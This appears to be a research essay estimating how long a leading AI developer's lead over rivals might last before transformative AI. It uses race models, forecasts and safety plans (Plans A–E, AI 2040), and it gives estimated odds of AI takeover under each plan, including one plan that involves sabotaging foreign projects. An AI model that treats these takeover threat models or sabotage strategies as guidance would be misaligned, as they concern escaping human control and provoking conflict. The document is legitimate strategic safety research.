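Suppose leads have a tipping point at 12 months. A follower less than 12 months behind understands and copies what the leader is doing, so the lead shrinks. A follower further back loses investors and staff, while the leader earns more money and has better AI to do its research, so the lead grows. Eventually that follower gives up or accepts whatever deal the leader offers.

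Suppose also that a lead's distance from the tipping point doubles every year. A nine-month lead then falls to six months after one year and to nothing after two. A 15-month lead grows to 18 months and then to 24. If many races began with leads spread evenly between zero and 24 months, three-quarters would start in Karnofsky's window of six to 24 months. After one year, 38% would still be in that window, and after two years, 19%.

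This version of the argument works only if small leads shrink, large ones grow, and they have enough time to move apart before TAI. If the distance from the tipping point doubled only every five years, 57% of the races would still be inside the window after two years.

### Would a follower give up?

Economists have studied a similar question in patent races, where the first firm to make an invention gets most of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) begins with two equally able firms, one of which starts slightly earlier. A firm's chance of making the discovery rises with its experience, and the later firm can never catch up in experience while the leader keeps working. A firm working alone would expect a profit, but if both race to the end, both should expect a loss.

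In this model, even a tiny head start makes the follower quit immediately. The leader will be the first to have enough experience to expect a profit even with a rival still in the race. From then on it will never quit, so the follower will have to. Both firms can see this from the beginning, so the follower saves its money by quitting then. It quits even though it might have won by luck, because it has no hope of becoming the favourite.

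The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. Fudenberg and colleagues also model research with two stages, where a follower might get lucky and finish the first stage before the leader. In this model, both firms may compete until one gets far enough ahead to drive the other out. A delay in seeing a rival's progress has a similar effect, because the follower can overtake the leader before the leader responds. As the delay shrinks to zero, the follower again quits at the start.

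How far ahead a firm must be before its rival gives up depends on the value of the patent and the cost of research. Suppose the patent is worth 100, second-stage research costs 20 a year, and a firm in that stage takes two years on average to succeed. At a discount rate of 10%, a firm alone in the second stage expects to make 50, while two firms there expect to make 27 each. If one firm has reached the second stage, a rival with an average of two years left in the first should continue only if its research costs less than about 14 a year.

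An AI follower has better reasons to continue than a firm in a patent race. It can sell a model that is second or third best, and its government may pay it to stay in the race for national security. Chinese developers have trailed American ones for years without giving up. A follower might still run out of money or chips, but discouragement alone is unlikely to turn a 12-month lead into an unlimited one.

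A follower could also stay in the race but try less hard. *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987) found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that effort rises as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) found the same in a two-stage race. One more success may leave the leader with almost no competition, but the same success may only bring the follower level with the leader, where competition is intense and expensive. The follower therefore spends less and tends to fall further behind.

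These models support only half of the argument that large leads grow and small leads shrink. They explain why a large lead might grow, but small leads tend to grow in them too. Only copying, which the models mostly leave out, would make small leads shrink.

Even the half they do support did poorly in an experiment. *Racing with uncertainty*, a later paper with almost the same title, tested Harris and Vickers's model with human participants. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were reasonably close, and the race did not move towards a monopoly as the gap widened. A lasting advantage in computing power is a better reason to expect a large AI lead to grow, because it widens the lead even if both companies try equally hard.

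### Followers that keep their distance

The economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues developed models of "step-by-step" innovation, in which a follower must match the leader's technology before surpassing it. Level firms have a strong reason to innovate, because close competition cuts into their profits. When one gets ahead, the other catches up through its own research or by imitation. Gaps keep opening and closing, so at any given time some industries have a leader while others are level.

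In a simple model, leads of between six months and two years can be common. Suppose two firms are level and each needs 24 months on average to make an advance. Once one succeeds, the other needs 12 months on average to match it. If the chance of success at each stage is the same every month and neither firm can get more than one advance ahead, one firm will be ahead half the time. About 39% of leads will last less than six months, 47% between six months and two years, and 14% longer.

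Leads between six months and two years are the most common in this example because it assumes that followers take 12 months on average to catch up. If they took only three months on average, just 14% of leads would last more than six months. The three-month average seems closer to the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, and the 12-month average closer to the race between American and Chinese developers.

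Copying can also keep a follower a steady distance behind. Suppose the leader has more chips and would gain half a month on its rival every month, but copying closes 5% of the gap each month. The gap then settles at ten months, where copying closes half a month each month and cancels the leader's gain. A wider gap shrinks because the rival has more to copy, and a narrower gap grows because the rival has less.

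| Lead at the start | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 5.7 months | 7.7 months |
| 10 months | 10 months | 10 months |
| 20 months | 15.4 months | 12.9 months |

This is the opposite of the tipping-point model, because short leads grow and long leads shrink. The only important difference between the two models is whether copying helps a distant follower more than a close one.

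A distant follower has more to copy than a close one. The leader's older work has also had longer to leak, while only a few people may know about its latest results. But a follower also needs skill to use what it copies, as East Germany's spying showed. Chinese developers have that skill, so the amount left to copy probably matters more for them.

The Chinese lag stayed between four and 14 months from 2023 to 2025, which also fits a steady gap better than one that closes completely or keeps growing. Three years is a short record, though, and automated research could make the leader's advantage in chips matter much more than it has.

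### Theft and cooperation by degrees

The two-sided argument also treats theft and cooperation as all or nothing. In the formula A = L + C − S, however, both the rival's waiting (C) and its theft (S) can take any value in between. Take a rival that would be 12 months behind without any copying. By the earlier estimates, it would save about five months by stealing all the leader's recent methods and 12 by stealing the finished system's weights. Magma would then have the following number of months:

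| What the rival steals | Rival doesn't wait | Rival waits 3 months | Rival waits 30 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 15 | 42 |
| Recent methods | 7 | 10 | 37 |
| Finished weights | 0 | 3 | 30 |

Four of the nine results are between six months and two years. Lifland and Siegmann's sentence describes a rival that steals everything and deploys at once, which gives Magma no time, and a rival that steals nothing and waits 30 months, which gives Magma 42 months. The nine combinations are not equally likely, but anyone who dismisses results between six months and two years has to explain why combinations other than those two would be rare.

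The case in which the rival neither steals the weights nor waits is a particular problem for the argument. Suppose theft either takes the weights or fails completely, and the rival either waits 30 months or doesn't wait at all. If successful theft and waiting each have a 50% chance and are independent, neither happens a quarter of the time, and Magma still has a lead of exactly 12 months. This case can be ruled out only if every rival that fails to steal the weights agrees to wait. A company that tries to steal Magma's system and fails seems more likely to keep racing.

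The argument is stronger when the rival is very close. OpenAI and Anthropic are less than two months apart, so a lead of six months to two years looks unlikely for them unless they agree to wait much longer than their leaders have proposed.

### Cases that fall in the middle

Cooperation and theft can happen in the same race. Suppose two American companies are tied and 12 months ahead of the best Chinese developer. They agree to slow down together, but the Chinese developer steals their recent methods and saves five months. The American companies then have seven months to work on safety, even if they meant their agreement to last for years.

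A rival that is close behind but equally careful can also give Magma enough time without any negotiation, and Magma might prefer the rival's system to its own. In a small model by Lifland and Siegmann, one company invests a third more resources in alignment than another, but luck also affects how well each system turns out. After testing its own system, the company that invested more has about a 30% chance of expecting its rival's system to lead to a better future than its own.

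In that model, Magma has a reason to wait for a particular rival to finish, which might take only a few months. Companies can therefore cooperate without agreeing to wait as long as two years.

They could also agree on a short pause. *Planning for extreme AI risks* lists a coordinated pause of more than about four months among the outcomes its Magma should plan for. A pause of that length, added to a two-month lead, would be just enough to bring Magma into Karnofsky's window.

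Longer agreements may end sooner than their signatories intend. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) compares an AI agreement with earlier arms control agreements. The START and New START nuclear treaties between the United States and Russia held for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran "barely made it two years". An AI agreement meant to last ten years could collapse after 15 months, leaving Magma with a window of between six months and two years.

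If the follower depends on leaks, the leader can also slow down without losing its lead. Suppose a follower gets everything new from the leader six months late and would make very slow progress without it. At full speed, the leader would finish a transformative system in 12 months and the follower in 18. If the leader takes 24 months instead, the follower finishes in month 30. That is 18 months after the leader could have finished, even though its lead is only six months.

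Thomas Larsen and Ryan Greenblatt, two AI safety researchers, recommend considering an early slowdown in their 2026 roadmap for AI companies. They think slowing down early has almost no downside if American companies coordinate, their security is poor, and most Chinese progress comes from leaked models and algorithms. American companies could then slow to the pace China would manage by itself. Without coordination, an American company that slows down will fall behind another.

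### What would planners do with the time?

The plans Greenblatt set out in October 2025 differ in both how much time is available and how it is used.

| Plan | Time for safety work | Who provides the time | What it allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | About 10 years | Governments, through strong international cooperation | Extensive safety research during a slow, controlled takeoff |
| B | 1–3 years | The US government | A concentrated safety effort |
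| C | 2–9 months | The leading company, from its own lead | A quick and perhaps rough handover of the work to AI |
| D | Almost none | A small team inside a company that is largely unwilling to slow down | Some safety research with limited computing power |

Karnofsky's window covers the lower half of Plan B's range. Plan C's range starts well below the window and ends three months inside it. Greenblatt also describes a Plan E, in which almost nobody makes a serious effort and the priority is to create political will. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E. He still thinks most effort should go into Plans C and D, where the staff and leaders of AI companies matter most.

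Plan A became the basis of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by a team that included Larsen, Greenblatt and Lifland. The scenario is a recommendation, not a forecast. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They first locate the world's AI chips and pause training while they set up inspections. Development then resumes under joint rules until AI matches the best human experts in the mid-2030s, when both countries pause again.

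They spend most of the remaining time using these expert-level systems, under heavy guard, to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. Rodriguez and Cox say the pause can continue indefinitely if the problem is still unsolved. Astral Codex Ten argues that the countries can't count on waiting forever, partly because each might have hidden some chips. *AI 2040* estimates that a country would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage from the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss.

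The other plans have less time. A guest post by Marsh uses the nickname "burning the lead" for Plan B, while *AI 2040* uses it for Plan C. In Marsh's version of Plan B, the US government first builds a lead of at least a year, partly by sabotaging foreign projects that refuse to cooperate. It then develops the most capable AI it can still control and uses up the lead on automated safety research. Sabotage could provoke a war, which is one reason the *AI 2040* team strongly prefers an agreement.

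Larsen and Greenblatt's roadmap gives detailed instructions for Plan C. It assumes a responsible company with a lead of one to 12 months over its competitors. About half of that range falls within Karnofsky's window. The company continues until its AI systems are capable enough to take over AI research and safety work, although they may not yet be trustworthy enough. It then stops making them more capable and spends most of its lead on making them trustworthy.

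The roadmap recommends this timing because more capable systems can do more safety work in each month of the pause. The company should save some of its lead, since the AI systems will also need time to develop safe successors after they take over this work. A company that starts with an unusually large lead can also pause earlier, but Larsen and Greenblatt think such a lead is pretty unlikely. They expect real companies to behave much less sensibly than the roadmap recommends, and think an AI takeover is arguably the most likely result even if a company follows it.

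Lifland compared the plans in a supplement to *AI 2040*. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports Lifland's median estimates for plans attempted from early 2029. Takeoff here means the time from AI that can do all of a company's coding to AI capable of taking over. The third column shows each plan's takeoff minus Plan D's one-year takeoff, and the last gives the range of odds from five team members.

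| Plan | Length of takeoff | Extra time compared with Plan D | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: international slowdown | 6 years | 5 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 1–2 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through US regulation | 1.5 years | 6 months | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company burns its lead | 1.1 years | about 1 month | 40% | 10–20% |
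| D: race | 1 year | none | 25% | 25–50% |

Plans B and C+ both add between six months and two years. Their combined odds total 16% using the lowest estimates and 40% using the highest, so the team doesn't dismiss the middle range. But these are the odds that a plan is carried out, and a company can have a long lead without using it. If the leader were 12 months ahead but raced anyway, the result would count as Plan D even though Magma's window was open.

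In Lifland's estimates, the first month of extra time seems to help more than the next year. The chance of avoiding a takeover rises from 25% under Plan D to 40% under Plan C, but only to 50% under Plan B. The extra month can't explain all of the first increase, since a company willing to use up its lead would probably also spend more on safety. Lifland is not confident in the exact figures, but they suggest that a delay shorter than Karnofsky's six-month minimum would still help.

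Some planners also aim for the middle range. Anthropic wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China, which is the upper two-thirds of Karnofsky's window. Its target and the ranges in these plans are evidence that informed people consider such leads possible. They are only weak evidence that such leads are likely, because planners have good reason to focus, as Karnofsky did, on leads long enough to be useful and short enough to require hard choices.

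These planners have also expected longer leads between companies than actually occurred. According to Hamamoto, when the *AI 2027* team checked its predictions in February 2026, the gap between the leading companies was closer to 0–2 months than to the scenario's 3–9 months.

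## How can one put a probability on a six-month lead?

Nobody seems to have published a forecast of how long the second developer will take to reach TAI after the first. Forecasters have predicted related things, such as how far the United States will be ahead on certain benchmarks. An analyst can build an estimate from those forecasts and from measured leads, but it depends heavily on the typical lead they assume.

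### What forecasters have predicted

The closest direct forecast comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus. In June 2025 it opened the question *How many months ahead of the rest of the world will the US be* (2025), which covers three benchmarks on 1 January 2027. By October 2025, 101 forecasters expected an American lead of 2.4 months on RE-Bench (a test of AI research engineering), 2.9 months on FrontierMath and 3.05 months on a "Top Capabilities Benchmark".

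Those figures look low now. In July 2026, Kimi K3 still scored lower on FrontierMath than an American model seven months older. The question also compares countries, so even a correct answer wouldn't show how far the leading American company is ahead of the next one.

In October 2026, none of the questions in a Metaculus list on artificial general intelligence (AGI) were about the gap between the first and second developers. They covered when AGI will arrive, who will build it and what the world will be like five years later. Surveys of experts have covered similar topics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that experts still think AI will most probably be about as important as electricity. This is somewhat relevant to whether AI will be transformative, but not to the gap between developers.

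Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, has a question about open-weight models. *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release* asks how old the best open model's closest closed equivalent will be in 2027, counting from the date when each became available. It gives these probabilities:

| Delay | Probability |
|---|---|
| More than 2 months | 72% |
| More than 6 months | 50% |
| More than 12 months | 26% |
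| More than 24 months | 6% |

Subtraction gives a 44% chance of a delay between six and 24 months. But only two people had traded on the question, so this is closer to a private opinion than a market forecast. Another Manifold question, *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, stood at 75% in April 2026 with 16 traders. That is hard to reconcile with a 26% chance of a delay above 12 months. One commenter objected that the gap had already been shorter than a year throughout 2025.

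Forecasts are scarce partly because it would be hard to check whether they were right. *Long list of AI questions*, written for Open Philanthropy in 2023, includes a question on the gap between the first AI that could automate 65% of current labour and a free, open-source equivalent. The list gives this question its highest rating for importance but marks it as impossible to resolve with a reasonable amount of effort. Someone would have to judge what an AI *could* automate, perhaps years before anybody used it that way.

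*AI 2027* and Greenblatt's plans give ranges without probabilities. The odds attached to safety plans, such as the 25% for Plan C in a table posted by Charbel Raphael, don't supply those probabilities either, because the odds depend on more than the length of the lead.

### More rivals, shorter leads

Bostrom's simple model, in which leads shrink as more projects join, also gives a rough idea of the leads to expect in today's race. If arrival dates are independent draws from one normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap between first and second is 1.13σ for two developers, 0.73σ for four and 0.67σ for five. For a spread of eight months, the results are:

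| Number of developers | Average lead if σ is 8 months | Chance that the lead exceeds 6 months | σ needed for an average lead of 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 months | 60% | 5.3 months |
| 3 | 6.8 months | 47% | 7.1 months |
| 4 | 5.9 months | 40% | 8.2 months |
| 5 | 5.3 months | 36% | 9.0 months |
| 10 | 4.3 months | 26% | 11.2 months |

With four developers and an average lead of six months, about 41% of leads are longer than six months. The share is below half because a few very long leads pull up the average.

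It is reasonable to treat today's race as having four evenly matched developers. Metaculus's page for *Will a major AI lab claim in 2025 that they have developed AGI?* also shows odds from 78 forecasters on who will build AGI first. They give Alphabet 33%, Anthropic 26%, OpenAI 22% and "other" 10.5%, with two more options sharing the rest. Economists measure market concentration by squaring each company's share and adding the results. Doing the same with these odds gives about 0.24, which is roughly the total for four developers with equal odds.

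The number of leading developers might still grow. In April 2025, Manifold's market *Will a new lab create a top-performing AI frontier model before 2028?* stood at 90%. It resolves yes if a developer outside a list of well-known Western companies reaches at least a clear second place. DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't on the list, so an existing Chinese developer could qualify.

The model treats all developers as equally good, but OpenAI and Anthropic are currently several months ahead of most others. Developers that start well behind seldom finish first or second, so including them shortens the expected lead by less than the table implies.

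### Shared methods and shared shocks

The σ in the model is easy to overestimate because it should include only the uncertainty that is independent between developers. Metaculus' range for the first general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036, but most of that uncertainty is about how hard the problem is, which affects every developer in the same way. Treating it all as independent, with a standard deviation of four years for each of four developers, would exaggerate the average lead, putting it at 35 months.

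If the dates of any two developers have a correlation of ρ, then

**σ = (standard deviation of each developer's date) × √(1 − ρ)**

If each of four developers' arrival dates has a standard deviation of four years and the average lead is six months, the dates must have a correlation of about 0.97. That is high but not absurd. A war that cut off the supply of Taiwanese chips might delay every developer by two years without changing any lead. Shared methods also keep the dates close together, because a discovery can't put its inventor a year ahead if every important idea reaches all the companies within three months.

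Some shocks affect developers less evenly. Chip controls slow Chinese developers much more than American ones, so they lower the correlation between the two groups' progress and lengthen the likely gap. A breakthrough that one company keeps secret has the same effect between that company and its rivals.

For similar reasons, subtracting one forecast date from another is a poor way to estimate a lead. In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said he expected full automation of AI research in about 2031 and AI that beats all humans on the job in about 2033, but thought the second milestone would probably follow within a year of the first. These forecasts are compatible because the difference between two medians can be larger than the median difference.

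The same thing can happen with two developers. Suppose three futures are equally likely:

| Future | First developer | Second developer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow rival | 2028 | 2033 | 5 years |
| Close race | 2030 | 2031 | 1 year |
| Late close race | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |

The median dates are 2030 and 2032, two years apart, although the lead is only one year in two of the three futures.

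### An illustrative estimate

The estimate below is an illustration, not a forecast with data behind every number. It uses a lognormal distribution, which suits leads because they can't be negative, are usually short and are occasionally very long. If the median lead is m months and the standard deviation of its logarithm is s, then

**chance of a lead above 6 months = 1 − Φ(ln(6/m) / s)**

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

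One can model the lead over the nearest rival as lognormal, with a median of three months and a log standard deviation of 0.9, so that about two-thirds of leads fall between 1.2 and 7.4 months. The median is a little longer than the public gap between OpenAI and Anthropic, to allow for unreleased models and for some widening once AI does the research. On the log scale, six months is ln(6/3)/0.9 = 0.77 standard deviations above the median, so under these assumptions the chance of a lead above six months is about **22%**.

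Epoch AI's average lag of seven months can serve as the median American lead over the best foreign rival. A log standard deviation of 0.5 puts about two-thirds of leads between 4.2 and 11.5 months, which fits the observed range of four to 14 months fairly well. The chance of an American lead above six months is then **62%**.

In both cases, the chance of a lead above 24 months is about 1%. Almost every lead that passes Karnofsky's minimum therefore falls inside his window, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the two-sided argument. A window of more than two years would require rivals to agree to wait.

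A leader whose nearest rival is less than six months behind can still have six months if the rival waits too. Suppose such a rival has a 15% chance of being as careful as the leader, so that its system doesn't close Karnofsky's window. The nearest rival is that close in 78% of cases, so this adds about 12 percentage points (15% of 78%) to the 22%, giving a **34%** chance that Magma has at least six months.

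The 15% is a judgement. It is well above zero because the heads of several leading developers have publicly backed a slowdown, but it is low because none of them has promised to wait for months after a competitor is ready.

Even so, 34% is somewhat high, because the second-placed company's caution doesn't stop the third. If the next threat is a Chinese developer that wouldn't wait and has a 62% chance of being more than six months behind, the second company's caution adds only seven percentage points instead of 12, for a total of 29%. Theft could lower that further. A company with the best available security has a 14% risk of losing its weights over six months, as calculated earlier, which would reduce the 29% to 25%.

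### Which input matters most?

The next table changes one input at a time and leaves out the corrections for a third developer and for theft. Before any input is changed, the result is 34%.

| Input | Low value | Result | High value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median lead over the nearest rival (3 months) | 1.5 months | 20% | 6 months | 58% |
| Log standard deviation (0.9) | 0.6 | 26% | 1.2 | 39% |
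| Chance that a close rival is careful (15%) | 0% | 22% | 30% | 45% |

Over these ranges, the median affects the probability most. Its low value is roughly today's public gap between the top two companies. Its high value is about the lead a company would have if it started two months ahead and its rival progressed slightly more than 20% slower during 18 months of automated research. Improving the estimate therefore starts with working out whether automated research will widen the gap between OpenAI and Anthropic.

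The chance that a rival is careful could matter just as much if companies made a serious agreement. If that chance were 50%, the result would be 61%, even with a median lead of three months. Companies and governments can also influence this input more directly than the others.

The spread matters less, and its effect depends on the median. If the median is below six months, a wider spread makes a six-month lead more likely, because more leads are unusually long. The effect reverses if the median is above six months, as it is for the foreign rival, where raising the log standard deviation from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the chance from 62% to 58%.

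The foreign estimate depends even more on the median, because seven months is so close to the six-month threshold.

| Median lead over the best foreign rival | Chance that it exceeds 6 months |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 8% |
| 4 months | 21% |
| 6 months | 50% |
| 7 months | 62% |
| 8 months | 72% |
| 10 months | 85% |

The three-month row is close to what Metaculus forecasters expected for January 2027. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, cites both the four-month average for open models in 2026 and the eight months that CAISI estimated for DeepSeek V4 Pro. The probability of a lead of six months or more is 21% with the first figure and 72% with the second, so forecasters may give very different probabilities only because they disagree about how to test models.

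Some analysts would choose a median below four months. The website State of AI argued in 2026 that the gap had become so small that whether a Chinese model took first place on a major leaderboard depended on release timing. FutureSearch thinks an open model could briefly take first place during a lull in closed releases. However, a brief first place among released models would be weak evidence about TAI.

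### Why today's gaps could mislead

The first developer to reach TAI might get there through an unusual breakthrough, in which case its lead would be longer than the gaps between ordinary releases.

Suppose one advance in ten is a breakthrough of this kind, and each breakthrough is three times as likely as an ordinary advance to be the step that reaches TAI. A breakthrough would then be that step in a quarter of cases. If the median lead after a breakthrough were nine months, about the shortest time a private rival took to match GPT-4, the chance of a six-month lead over the nearest rival would rise from 22% to 33%, before counting careful rivals. But a leader can also be ahead because of a lucky result that its rivals reproduce within weeks, as DeepSeek nearly did with OpenAI's first reasoning model.

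Any estimate is less certain because there is no agreed threshold for TAI. Metaculus forecasters expect the first "weakly general" AI in September 2027 and the first general AI in November 2030. If two developers are a few months apart, which one is ahead could easily depend on the definition used, just as GPT-6 Astra leads on mathematics and Claude Fable 5.1 on software.

Faster progress would reduce this problem but not remove it. Greenblatt's median expectation is that automated research would produce four or five years of progress in one year. At that rate, developers would cover what now takes three years in seven to nine months, which is still longer than a six-month lead.

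People may also be slow to recognise that a developer has reached the threshold. Another Metaculus question, *50 years after the first AGI becomes publicly known* (2024), asks how many hours historians will say passed between the system coming online and the public learning of it. In October 2024 the median of 60 forecasts was 1,210 hours, or about 50 days. The upper quartile was about seven months, and the forecasters gave a 17% chance that the gap would exceed 10,000 hours, or nearly 14 months. A second developer could match the first during that time without the public knowing about either system.

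Even well-informed observers misjudge how close rivals are. In June 2026, when the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned of dangerous AI within months, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that China and Japan had closed in on the American frontier faster than intelligence agencies expected. A day earlier, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) had called China's progress one of the biggest unknowns in AI security. The open Chinese model GLM-5.2 had just impressed Silicon Valley by matching Claude Opus 4.8 on agentic tasks.

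Magma would have the same difficulty, and it should not conclude that it has a six-month lead just because it measures one. Suppose its true lead follows the distribution above, with a median of three months, and its measurements are usually within a factor of about 1.6 of the truth. If it measures a lead of six months, the chance that the true lead is at least that long is only 35%. Because short leads are much more common than long ones, a measurement of six months is more likely to be an overestimate than an underestimate. To be 80% sure of having at least six months, Magma would need to measure a lead of about 12 months.
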